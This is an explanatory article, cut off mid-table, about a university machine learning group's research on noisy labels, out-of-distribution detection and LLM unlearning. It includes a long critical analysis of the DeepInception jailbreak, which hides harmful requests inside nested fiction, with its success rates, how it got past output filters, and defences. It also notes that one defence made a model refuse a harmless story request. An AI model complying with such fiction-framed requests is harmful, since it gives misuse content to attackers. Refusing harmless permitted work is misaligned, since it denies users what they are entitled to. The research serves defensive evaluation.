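# The Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning Group at Hong Kong Baptist University

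## The group and its early work on wrong labels and unfamiliar inputs

Bo Han directs the Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning (TMLR) Group at Hong Kong Baptist University. The university lists Han as an associate professor and as a visiting scientist at RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Han was earlier a postdoctoral fellow. In an undated leaflet, the group says its members are in Hong Kong, Melbourne, Shanghai, Nottingham and Sydney. It lists RIKEN, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Microsoft Research, NVIDIA and Tencent among its partners, and gives its aim as "building trustworthy and efficient learning and reasoning algorithms, theories and systems".

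Han gives the loose term "trustworthy" a more specific meaning in a recent position article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. According to Hong Kong Baptist University's summary, *Professor HAN Bo discusses why robustness and reliability must move from afterthought*, he argues that developers should design reliability in from the start because they cannot add it afterwards. He applies this to learning, reasoning, planning and models that combine text with images or sound. He says that small clean datasets often work better than large dirty ones, that people should be able to follow a model's reasoning and find the faulty step, and that a surgical robot needs symbolic rules that engineers can verify, alongside its neural network.

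Han's own research began with the problem of dirty data. Co-teaching, the first method described below, dates from Han's doctoral years in Sydney, but Han's home page still lists it among the papers that represent the group. The same list includes DeepInception, a later method for getting language models to answer requests that their developers trained them to refuse.

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired output on a given example. A gradient step changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower set of data. Memorisation means fitting individual training examples, including their mistakes, rather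 than learning a pattern that carries over to new ones.

### Wrong labels

Labels for training images often come from web searches or paid crowd workers, and some are wrong. A large network can eventually memorise the wrong labels too, but it usually learns the correct ones first. Correct labels follow patterns that thousands of images share, and the early gradient steps mostly pick up those patterns. A wrong label does not fit them, so the network learns it later, as an exception. Early in training, a low loss on an image therefore suggests that its label agrees with what the network has learned from the other images.

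The obvious way to use this is to let a network train only on its own low-loss examples. The trouble is that its errors feed themselves. A wrong label that slips through once gets trained on, which lowers its loss, which makes it likelier to slip through again. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, used two networks instead, with the same architecture but different random starting parameters, and so with somewhat different errors. Training data arrive in small batches, and for each batch the procedure is:

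1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. Each network keeps a fixed share of the batch, the examples on which its own loss is lowest.
3. Each network takes a gradient step on the examples that the *other* one kept.

The share kept starts near one and falls. In epoch T (an epoch is one pass through the training set) it is

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1),

where T_k is 10 and τ equals the noise rate, the fraction of labels that are wrong. At the start the networks have memorised nothing, so all the data are safe to use. By the tenth epoch memorisation has become a danger and the procedure discards as many examples as there should be wrong labels.

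If half the labels in the training set are wrong, a batch of 128 images has about 64 with correct labels. In epoch 5 each network keeps a share of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 96 images, so at least about 32 of those are wrongly labelled. From epoch 10 each keeps 64. If 60 of network A's 64 are correctly labelled, the four wrongly labelled ones go to network B, which trains on them. A trains on them only if B also selects them. Han and colleagues compare this to students marking each other's exam papers. They don't prove that it works, and they leave the theory to future work.

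They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, after corrupting some of the labels. "Symmetric" noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other nine classes. "Pair" noise gives every mislabelled image in a class the label of the same other class, much as an annotator might confuse two similar breeds. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, in per cent, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs. MentorNet here is the version in which a single network picks its own low-loss examples, and F-correction first estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each of the others.

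| Noise | Ordinary training | F-correction | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.25 | 84.55 | 80.76 | 82.32 |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.87 | 59.83 | 71.10 | 74.02 |
| Pair, 45% | 49.50 | 6.61 | 58.14 | 72.62 |

When half the labels are wrong, Co-teaching scores 25 points higher than ordinary training. Most of that gain comes from the low-loss rule, since MentorNet gains 22 points without Co-teaching's second network. The second network helps more under pair noise, where it adds 14 points. At 20% noise, F-correction does better than both Co-teaching and MentorNet.

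The comparison with ordinary training favours Co-teaching in two ways. First, accuracy is averaged over the last ten epochs, after the ordinary network has memorised the errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Han and colleagues' curves show the ordinary network's accuracy rising very high and then falling, so stopping early would have closed part of the gap. Second, they gave Co-teaching the true noise rate, which a user would have to estimate, and the method is sensitive to it. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, discarding half of each batch gave 91.32% accuracy, discarding 62.5% gave 98.62%, and discarding 75% gave 79.43%.

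The low-loss rule can discard correctly labelled pictures. An unusual one, such as a cat photographed from behind, has a high loss because it departs from the common pattern, just as a mislabelled picture does. The rule drops it, so the networks never train on it and its loss stays high. The damage is probably worst for rare classes and odd cases, which are often the ones a user most needs the classifier to get right. The rule also weakens when labelling mistakes are systematic. Under 45% pair noise, 55% of a class has the right label and 45% has a single wrong one, so the wrong label also begins to look like a pattern.

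Han's next method tries to undo the effect of wrong labels that a network has already learned. *Pumpout*, a preprint by Han, Niu and colleagues (2018), introduced the idea by comparing it to correcting a sum. If you have added up a hundred numbers and then learn that ten of them don't belong, you can subtract those ten instead of starting again. The equivalent of subtraction is gradient ascent, a step that raises the loss on an example. The published version, *SIGUA* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2020), sorts each batch into three groups by loss. Low-loss examples get an ordinary gradient descent step. Middle-loss examples get an ascent step, scaled by a factor of 0.01 in most of the experiments with this rule. The method ignores the examples with the highest loss.

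The method does not apply gradient ascent to the examples with the highest loss, although the preprint version did. Han and colleagues explain that a very high loss means the network has not memorised the label, so there is nothing to undo. Examples with a middling loss are also likely to have wrong labels, but the network has partly learned them. The ascent is scaled down because at full strength it can destroy the training.

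Their most striking demonstration used MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong. Two networks memorised the full training set over 150 epochs and scored 23% on clean test images. Ignoring the wrong labels for another 150 epochs raised accuracy to 59% in one network and 41% in the other, while weak gradient ascent on the wrong labels raised both to 95%. But Han and colleagues used the true labels to decide which examples were wrong, and those labels would not be available in practice. In another test, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the images swapped for pictures from another dataset, the procedure had to identify bad examples from their losses. Ascent then scored 81.31%, and ignoring the suspected examples scored 79.72%. That gain of about 1.6 points is a fairer measure of what SIGUA offers in practice. Later attempts to remove knowledge from language models used much the same reversal of the gradient.

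These figures date from 2018 and 2020 and come from small networks and mostly artificial noise, so they do not show how either method compares with those in use in 2026. Later papers still draw on the ideas behind the methods. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes selecting examples that are probably clean as effective, but says that a schedule fixed in advance may not be the best one and may suit only particular datasets. *COLUR* (2025) combines unlearning with training on noisy labels, as SIGUA did.

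### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will assign an eleventh kind to one of the ten, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs from classes or sources absent from the training data, while still classifying familiar inputs correctly. By 2022 there were many detectors but very little theory about when to expect them to work.

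Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, put the question in the terms of learning theory. The paper, of which Han is a co-author, won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Its definition needs two ingredients. One is a set H of classifiers to choose from. The other is a set of possible worlds, where each world D fixes what familiar inputs look like, what unfamiliar ones look like, and in what proportion the two turn up in use. The risk R_D(h) is the average loss of classifier h in world D, counting errors on both kinds of input. OOD detection is learnable if there is one algorithm A which, given a sample S of n labelled familiar examples and nothing else, satisfies

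E_S [ R_D(A(S)) − inf_h R_D(h) ] ≤ ε(n) for every world D in the set,

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Put less formally, with enough familiar data the algorithm gets as close as you like to the best classifier in H, and it does so at a common rate in every world, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is often impossible. OOD detection is not learnable if some world in the set has familiar and unfamiliar inputs that overlap, any proportion of the two may occur, and, for each kind of input, H contains a classifier that is perfect on that kind alone. The last condition is weak, since a classifier that calls everything unfamiliar is perfect on unfamiliar inputs.

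An extreme case shows why. Suppose there is only one possible input, x, and both familiar and unfamiliar sources produce it. If a proportion α of the inputs is unfamiliar, a classifier that calls x familiar is wrong with frequency α, and one that calls it unfamiliar is wrong with frequency 1 − α. The right choice is "familiar" if α is 0.1 and "unfamiliar" if α is 0.9. Either way, the wrong choice adds 0.8 to the error rate. But the training sample holds only familiar examples, so however large it is, it looks the same in both cases, and the algorithm has to behave the same way in both. The general proof rests on the same fact. Because the algorithm has no information about α, its expected risk is a straight line when plotted against α. The best achievable risk is a line with a bend in it, so the algorithm cannot achieve it at every α.

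Fang and colleagues show that detection does become learnable when every unfamiliar input is more than some fixed distance from every familiar one, provided that the space of inputs is closed and bounded and the familiar classes are themselves learnable. Under these conditions, a simple detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples meets the definition. Intuitively, a large enough sample includes a training example close to practically every familiar input, while every unfamiliar input is more than the fixed distance from all of them.

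Without a guaranteed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable. Fully connected networks can learn detection across all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, since each has finitely many pixels with finitely many values, but there are so many possible images that I doubt the guarantee means much for any real training set.

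In practice, this separates easy detection tasks from hard ones. Handwritten digits and colour photographs differ in both subject and style, so the theory is encouraging there. CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 are alike in style and partly in subject, so their distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible in such cases. In a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the results to AUROC, a common measure of detector performance that gives the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. They again advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

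In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), Garov and Chaudhuri, who are independent of the group, call the existing theory "highly pessimistic" about a task that works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly means that one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the required size vary. They show that several negative results become positive under the looser standard. This seems unlikely to change the one-input example above, where no number of familiar examples is enough. It is more likely to affect the impossibility results that depend on a common rate.

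A vision-language model can supply outside knowledge to help make up for the shortage of unfamiliar examples. CLIP, the best-known model of this type, turns images and phrases into vectors and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's vector with those of the candidate labels and picks the closest. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added thousands of labels that should not fit familiar images. Here "unfamiliar" means outside the user's list of labels, though CLIP's training data may well have included the object.

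Their method, NegLabel, starts from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database. It measures how far each word's vector lies from those of the known labels and keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. The distance it uses is close to the distance from the nearest known label, with a small allowance so that one eccentric label cannot disqualify a good word. An image then gets the score

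S = (sum over known labels of e^(similarity/t)) / (the same sum over known and negative labels together),

where t is a constant that magnifies small differences in similarity. Images that score below a threshold count as unfamiliar.

Suppose that the known labels are "cat" and "dog", the negative labels are "violin", "volcano" and "invoice", and t is 0.05. A photograph of a cat might have a similarity of 0.3 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to each of the others, which gives a score of about 0.95. A photograph of a violin, at 0.3 for "violin" and 0.1 for everything else, scores about 0.03. Without the negative labels, CLIP could only have compared the violin with "cat" and "dog". Because the score adds up all the known labels, a photograph of a husky that CLIP rates as similar to both "husky" and "malamute" still scores high, as long as both are known labels. With 10,000 negative labels, a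 few will match a familiar image by chance, so NegLabel splits the negative labels into groups, computes a score for each group and averages the scores.

NegLabel with CLIP reached an AUROC of 94.21% on a benchmark built around the thousand classes of ImageNet, without training on those classes. Jiang and colleagues report that this beat many methods that did train on them. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 25.40% of unfamiliar ones.

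That was the state of the art in 2024, but later work has surpassed it. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats negative labels as useful but criticises the rules of thumb for choosing them, which capture the relations between meanings poorly and struggle with hard false negatives. It corrects for the resulting bias and reports better results on several benchmarks. *NegAS* (2026) applies the idea to object detection, the task of locating things within a picture, and uses a language model instead of a dictionary to propose the candidate words.

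### Noise in reasoning

The group later extended its work on bad training data to language models. In chain-of-thought prompting, a user shows the model a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) introduced NoRa, a benchmark in which some of that reasoning is irrelevant or wrong. Irrelevant steps lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, by 1.4 to 19.8% compared with clean examples, and inaccurate steps lowered it by 2.2 to 40.4%. Asking models to correct themselves helped little, so the proposed remedy gives the model one clean example to contrast with the noisy ones.

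*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) draws more directly on Co-teaching. It trains language models to reason through reinforcement learning, rewarding good answers without using an answer key. A model that rewards itself for agreeing with its own majority answer can settle on a wrong answer and give it more and more consistently, a form of the self-reinforcing error that Co-teaching addressed in 2018. In one version of the method, a second, slowly changing copy of the model supplies the answers to agree with. Zhang and colleagues name Co-teaching as an inspiration for this version, alongside two methods for learning from unlabelled images. The similarity is partial, because the copy is a running average of the model it teaches, whereas Co-teaching's two networks taught each other as equals.

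With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base, this version scored 92.42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 89.76% for simple majority voting and 87.26% for training with the correct answers. But on the much harder problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, it scored 14.48%, below majority voting at 15.83% and training with the correct answers at 17.15%.

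## DeepInception and how to read its results

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix the weaknesses, and the TMLR Group has also used them to stress-test measures of unlearning. *DeepInception* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the group's own jailbreak, which places the forbidden request inside a story within a story. It needs no training and no access to the model's parameters, so it was easy to try on commercial models. Li and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, by which time the tests included GPT-4o. All the models they tested are now old, so the scores are only of historical interest.

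### Obedience or context

The idea came from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, and 65% were willing to give potentially dangerous ones. In Li and colleagues' analogy, the attacker is the experimenter, the language model is the volunteer, and the content of the story is the person receiving the shocks. They argue that the nested fiction gradually leads the model into "self-loss", a state in which it follows instructions without considering the danger of what it writes.

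The analogy to Milgram's experiment is incomplete because authority cannot explain why a model refuses a direct request for harmful content but sometimes answers one made through a story. The user has the same authority in both cases. Milgram's volunteers also thought they were hurting a real person, whereas a story presents the harm as imaginary.

Li and colleagues give a formal version of the argument as well. Let X be the direct request, H the harmful answer, X′ the added story framing, and H′ the story text that the model writes along with H. Then

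p(H, H′ | X, X′) = p(H | H′, X, X′) · p(H′ | X, X′).

This is the ordinary product rule of probability, which holds for any text. The substantive claim is that the first factor on the right can be large even if the model would almost never give H in reply to X alone. As support, Li and colleagues cite Milgram and then offer a measurement.

The measurement is perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a text of n tokens it is

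PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | everything before it) ).

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Li and colleagues took a fixed set of harmful answers, obtained from another model with another attack. They measured how predictable those answers were when placed after Llama-2's responses to three kinds of prompt: DeepInception, a direct request, and PAP, an attack that rewrites the request to be persuasive. Perplexity was lowest after DeepInception.

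But the three sets of responses were already very different. On a scale where 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance, they averaged 2.26 for DeepInception, 1.31 for PAP and 1.00 for direct requests, so the model had refused every direct request. Harmful text is bound to be less predictable right after a refusal than after a story on the same subject. The evidence supports only the claim that context changes which text is likely. A test of obedience would have to vary the authority while keeping the subject fixed, or check whether harmless text on the same subject becomes just as predictable.

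In an appendix, Li and colleagues offer a simpler explanation that fits their data better. A model may treat a crime in a story as part of the plot and follow the surface instruction without accounting for the consequences. They add that this does not imply moral judgement or autonomy in the model.

### What the harmfulness score measures

To score an attack, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5. A 1 is a refusal, a 2 is a warning or some general and unobjectionable information, and a 5 is complete fulfilment of the request. The harmfulness score is the average rating as a percentage of 5:

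harmfulness score = (average rating / 5) × 100.

A model that refuses everything therefore scores 20%. GPT-4's score of 41.6% is an average rating of 2.08, which is 27% of the way from constant refusal to constant compliance. It is easily misread as the share of attacks that worked. GPT-4 would get this score if it complied fully with 27% of requests and refused the rest, or if it answered 92% with harmless generalities, rated 2, and the remaining 8% with something rated 3. The average does not distinguish between these cases, although the first would be a serious failure and the second hardly a failure at all.

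The main test used a subset of AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, with duplicates removed. The baseline, PAIR, is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. The last two columns give DeepInception's score with a defence added. One defence is a reminder to behave responsibly, and the other is an example of a refusal.

| Model | PAIR | DeepInception | With reminder | With example refusal |
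|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 41.6 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 46.4 | 20.8 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.6 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Llama-2 | 20.0 | 42.8 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Vicuna | 49.2 | 71.2 | 66.0 | 71.6 |

DeepInception beat PAIR on every model here. PAIR's 20.0% on GPT-4 and Llama-2 means the judge gave all its responses the lowest rating, so on those models DeepInception beat an attack that achieved nothing. Other attacks did better. CipherChat, which communicates with the model in cipher, outscored DeepInception on all three OpenAI models, and two attacks that use the model's parameters reached about 86% on Vicuna.

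DeepInception did much worse on a second set of requests, which Li and colleagues call Jailbench. Llama-3-8B scored 21.6%, or 1.08 out of 5, which is barely distinguishable from constant refusal. GPT-4 scored 22.6%, a result worth quoting alongside its 41.6% on AdvBench. GPT-4o scored 22.8%, also about half its AdvBench score. PAP beat DeepInception on all five models, with scores between 28.8% and 32.2%. An extended, automated version of DeepInception scored between 30.9% and 69.9%, though PAP still beat it on Llama-3-8B.

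The results for Anthropic's models were similarly mixed. Claude 3 Haiku scored 39.6% and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet 22.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the attack is still effective against Claude's safeguards, which is fair for Haiku but hardly for Sonnet. They give one example for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, but no score.

Some of the paper's figures also need checking before use. Falcon, an older open model, scores 69.6% on the AdvBench subset in the main results but 37.6% in an appendix that compares the subset with the full 520 requests. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it also appears in a separate table that uses a different scale, on which a refusal scores 0. Falcon's full-set score of 66.4% also suggests an error, because the other four models' scores in that comparison differ by less than five points between the subset and the full set. GPT-4 scores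 11.2% in the separate table. The rating criteria there differ too, but a reader who saw only that table would get a very different impression of the attack.

Other entries are impossible. Li and colleagues tested whether a jailbreak carries over to later requests that the user makes directly, without the story. PAIR's scores in that test include 0.0% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 19.6% for Llama-2, but an average of ratings from 1 to 5 can't be below 20% of the maximum, so the comparison with PAIR is unusable for those models. DeepInception's own entries are possible, but they don't support the claim that later requests produce more harmful content than the initial attack. That happened only with Falcon. After two direct requests, GPT-4's score fell from 41.6% to 27.2% and Vicuna's from 71.2% to 50.9%. Both were still above the 20% minimum, so some of the effect seems to persist.

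### Defences and filters

The reminder brought GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-2 down to the lowest possible score or within two points of it. Vicuna lost only about five points, and GPT-3.5's score rose. A likely explanation is that a reminder strengthens a tendency to refuse that a model has already learned in safety training, and does little where that tendency is weak.

The example refusal worked on the same three models, but it also made Llama-2 refuse a harmless request for a science fiction story. Part of the low score may therefore come from the model refusing to write any stories at all, which most users would not accept as a fix.

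Output filters check the model's response rather than the prompt. Li and colleagues ran the responses to the full AdvBench set through two filters, OpenAI's moderation tool and LlamaGuard, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's tool passed 94.0% of GPT-3.5's responses and all of GPT-4's. LlamaGuard passed 88.5% and 96.9%, respectively.

Li and colleagues take this to mean that the attack gets past filters. Their best evidence is a separate check of the responses the GPT-4 judge gave the top rating. Both filters passed 90% of these for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4. A harmful plan told as fiction may not look much like the text a filter is built to catch.

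The filters may also have had little to catch. GPT-4's average on the full set was 45.5%, or about 2.3 out of 5, and an average that low requires more than a third of the responses to be rated 1 or 2. A filter should pass those, so the high pass rates over the whole set are weak evidence that the filters failed. The top-rated responses are harder to dismiss, but there the filters disagree with the judge, which is also a language model. Its top rating means that a response appeared to fulfil the request, but doesn't show whether the instructions would work. People with the relevant knowledge would have to read the responses to settle the matter.

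### Rescoring against guidelines

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing that. The paper, which is independent of the TMLR Group and appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests ten jailbreaks, including DeepInception. For each of 200 harmful questions, it lists the specific things and steps that a useful answer would have to contain, 4.3 items on average. A judge model only has to check which items are present, and the score is the share that it finds. A response with one item out of five scores 20%, and a refusal scores 0.

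This leaves less to the judge's discretion. The variance across judge models was at least 76% lower than under older scoring systems. Two human experts also labelled 700 responses. They agreed with the main judge model on 97% and 95% of them, and with each other on 93%.

These are the results, in per cent, on the 180 questions that all the models refuse when asked directly:

| Model | DeepInception | PAIR |
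|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.16 | 11.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.41 | 15.20 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.33 | 13.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.94 | 14.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 13.94 |
| Average | 8.68 | 13.83 |

The ranking from the original paper is reversed on every model except GPT-3.5. On Llama-2, PAIR scored no better in Li and colleagues' test than if the model had refused every request, but it now scores twice as high as DeepInception, which suggests that their version of PAIR was weak. DeepInception came sixth of the ten attacks, and even the best averaged only about 30%, although success rates above 90% had been claimed for some of them on earlier benchmarks.

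GPT-4's score of 4.94% does not show that the 41.6% score was wrong, because the questions, the version of GPT-4 and the scale all changed. Huang and colleagues also scored only the first 512 tokens of each response, which could lower the score of an attack that produces long stories, although they cite earlier work as showing that this length is enough.

Their explanation of why earlier scores were wrong is less convincing for DeepInception. They write that its responses contain so much irrelevant material that older judge models underrate them. But in their comparison of four scoring systems, DeepInception scores 10.2% under the guidelines and 10.8%, 24.1% and 35.9% under the three older systems. The older judges may have underrated individual responses, but their average scores were, if anything, higher.

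The choice of judge also greatly affects results in other work. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) reports DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna-7B under several judges, ranging from 58% with a small specialised classifier to 96% with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Newer models

Scores for DeepInception on models released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so we have to guess its current strength from related attacks. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 attacks, including three fixed prompts that had circulated online but not DeepInception. The three prompts succeeded on 53 to 99% of questions with GPT-3.5 and on 0 to 2% with Llama 3 and 3.1. DeepInception is also a fixed prompt, and its score of 21.6% on Llama-3-8B fits that pattern. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers remained more effective. PAIR, for example, still succeeded more than 15% of the time against eight defences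 at once.

Fictional and hypothetical framings still sometimes work. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) covers seven small open models. Hypothetical framing drew a harmful or partly harmful response 53.4% of the time, and roleplay did so 14.0% of the time. Across all the attacks, 29.1% of responses were harmful or partly harmful, but only 2.6% were outright harmful, so most of the apparent success came from counting partly harmful ones.

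Large commercial models now vary widely in their resistance to jailbreaks. On a 100-point scale of robustness to PAIR, *aiXamine* (2026) scores Claude 4.5 at 96, GPT-5 at 75, Gemini 3 at 20 and the older GPT-4o at 5. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its tests found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

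When a jailbreak does succeed on a strong model, the answers may be better than those DeepInception obtained in 2023 and 2024. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33.1%, but reduced the more capable Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%.

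## How to check whether a language model has unlearned something

A jailbreak can succeed because a model that refuses a request may still contain the information needed to answer it. LLM unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, such as private information, copyrighted text or facts useful for making weapons, and keeps the rest. The surest way to remove the knowledge would be to train a new model without the offending data, but that is too expensive for a large model, so researchers try to get the same result with a little further training.

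The targeted data are the training examples whose content the model should lose, and the rest of its training data are non-targeted. Unlearning aims to remove the targeted knowledge and retain everything else. Either goal is trivial alone, since damaging the model until it outputs only nonsense achieves perfect removal and leaving it unchanged achieves perfect retention.

The group's main tests use TOFU, a benchmark of 200 authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it unlearn the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). Since the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned these facts anywhere else.

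*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) sets out the group's procedure for judging unlearning results, called unlearning with control (UWC). The evaluator adjusts the unlearned models until they retain similar amounts of the knowledge they should keep, then compares how well each has removed the targeted knowledge. Both steps need a metric, so Wang and colleagues chose one first.

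### Choosing a metric

Wang and colleagues considered five ways to score how much of an answer a model remembers:

- Perplexity, which is low when the model finds the correct answer predictable.
- ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's own answer and the correct one, based on the longest run of words that both contain in the same order.
- Exact memorisation, the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the correct text up to that point.
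- Extraction strength, which depends on how little of the answer the model must see before it completes the rest exactly.
- KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model.

They settled on extraction strength. For an answer of n tokens it is

extraction strength = 1 − k/n,

where k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model completes the answer word for word. If a model needs the first 4 tokens of a 10-token answer, it scores 0.6. If it needs none it scores 1, and if it never gets the ending right it scores 0. The average over the targeted data should be low after unlearning, and the average over non-targeted data should stay high.

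Extraction strength partly measures how well a model remembers exact phrasing. Before any unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B averaged 0.7735 on the answers in the 5% task but only 0.4126 on paraphrases of them. The facts were the same, so a model could lower its score by forgetting the phrasing while retaining the facts. Wang and colleagues therefore report scores for both the original answers and the paraphrases.

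To choose among the metrics, they put unlearned models through four stress tests. They tried to extract answers with two jailbreak prompts. They trained simple decoders to read answers from the models' middle layers (probing). They fine-tuned the models again for one pass on the data targeted for unlearning (relearning). Finally, they replaced 5% of the tokens in the correct text with random ones before scoring (token noise).

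Stress tests are bound to change a metric's scores, so Wang and colleagues required only that the scores before and after a test correlate linearly across two language models, three task sizes and four unlearning methods. A metric with a high correlation ranks the models in much the same order both times, which they take as a sign that it reflects stored knowledge and not just surface behaviour. Relearning disrupted the metrics most, and extraction strength was the most robust to it. Extraction strength also did best under probing, where perplexity on non-targeted data showed a negative correlation. Under jailbreaking and token noise, extraction strength, perplexity and exact memorisation performed about equally.

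But a stable ranking does not show that any knowledge is gone. If three unlearned models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and then 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after relearning, the correlation is 1, even though all three have recovered most of what they were supposed to lose. The criterion can still show that a metric orders models consistently, which is useful for comparing methods.

The stress tests have problems too. Wang and colleagues say in an appendix that a proper test should change a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge, and that jailbreaking and probing fit this better than relearning and token noise. Jailbreaking hardly separated extraction strength from the closest competing metrics, so their case for extraction strength depends largely on probing. But they trained the probing decoders on all of TOFU, including the answers the model was supposed to unlearn, so the decoders may have learned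 some of those answers themselves.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *OpenUnlearning*. Their team is independent of the TMLR Group, though three members helped create TOFU. They trained 30 small models on data that included the targeted facts and 30 on data that did not, then checked how well each of 12 metrics distinguished the two groups of models. Extraction strength achieved an AUROC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The truth ratio, which compares the probability of a correct answer with that of a similar wrong one, scored slightly higher, at 0.95.

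They also replaced the linear correlation with a comparison to a model that had never trained on the targeted data. For relearning, the measure is

R = min(a/b, 1),

where a is the rise in the never-trained model's score and b is the rise in the unlearned model's. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model picked up the facts no faster than a complete newcomer to them. Extraction strength got 0.68, so models that looked clean by this metric often relearned suspiciously fast. It did better under quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits, and it had the best overall score of the 12 metrics, 0.85 against 0.80 for exact memorisation. Probing told Dorna and colleagues almost nothing. Their decoder had trained only on non-targeted data and recovered little, which adds to the doubts about the earlier probing result, although the models and layers differed.

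So an independent test supports extraction strength as the best single metric of those tried. That test used only one model, with a billion parameters, and one benchmark, TOFU.

### Equalising retention

Even with a good metric, raw scores are hard to compare. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent (GA), which raises the model's loss on the targeted data, reduced extraction strength to 0.0000 on both targeted and non-targeted data, so the model also lost what it was meant to keep. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler variant, left 0.0891 on targeted data and 0.4991 on non-targeted data, compared with the original model's 0.8277 on non-targeted data. GA removed more and NPO retained more, but the scores alone don't show how to weigh removal against retention.

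UWC deals with this by moving each unlearned model part of the way back towards the original. If θ stands for all the parameters, the mixed model is

θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after.

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the fully unlearned one at α = 1. With α = 0.3, a parameter that unlearning had moved from 2.0 to 3.0 would end up at 2.3. Wang and colleagues use the largest α that keeps extraction strength on non-targeted data above a fixed share of its original value. They set that share at 90% for Llama-2-7B, which gives a floor of about 0.745, and at 95% for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. Extraction strength on this data falls fairly steadily as α rises, so they can find the largest acceptable α by repeatedly halving the range.

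They considered adjusting each method's own settings until retention matched, but those settings have abrupt effects, and even intensive tuning often failed to reach the desired retention. Each attempt would also require running the unlearning again. Mixing works the same way for any method and needs no further training.

However, the result describes the mixed model, not the one the unlearning method produced. Wang and colleagues also measured retention only on 400 questions about other invented authors, so this measure does not show whether the model can still follow instructions or do arithmetic.

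### The comparison

The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B after mixing. The first three columns of figures are for targeted data, where lower is better, and the last shows retention in the 5% task. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on non-targeted data to GA, while KL adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that data. PO trains the model to say it doesn't know, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the targeted text.

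| Method | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task | Retention, 5% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
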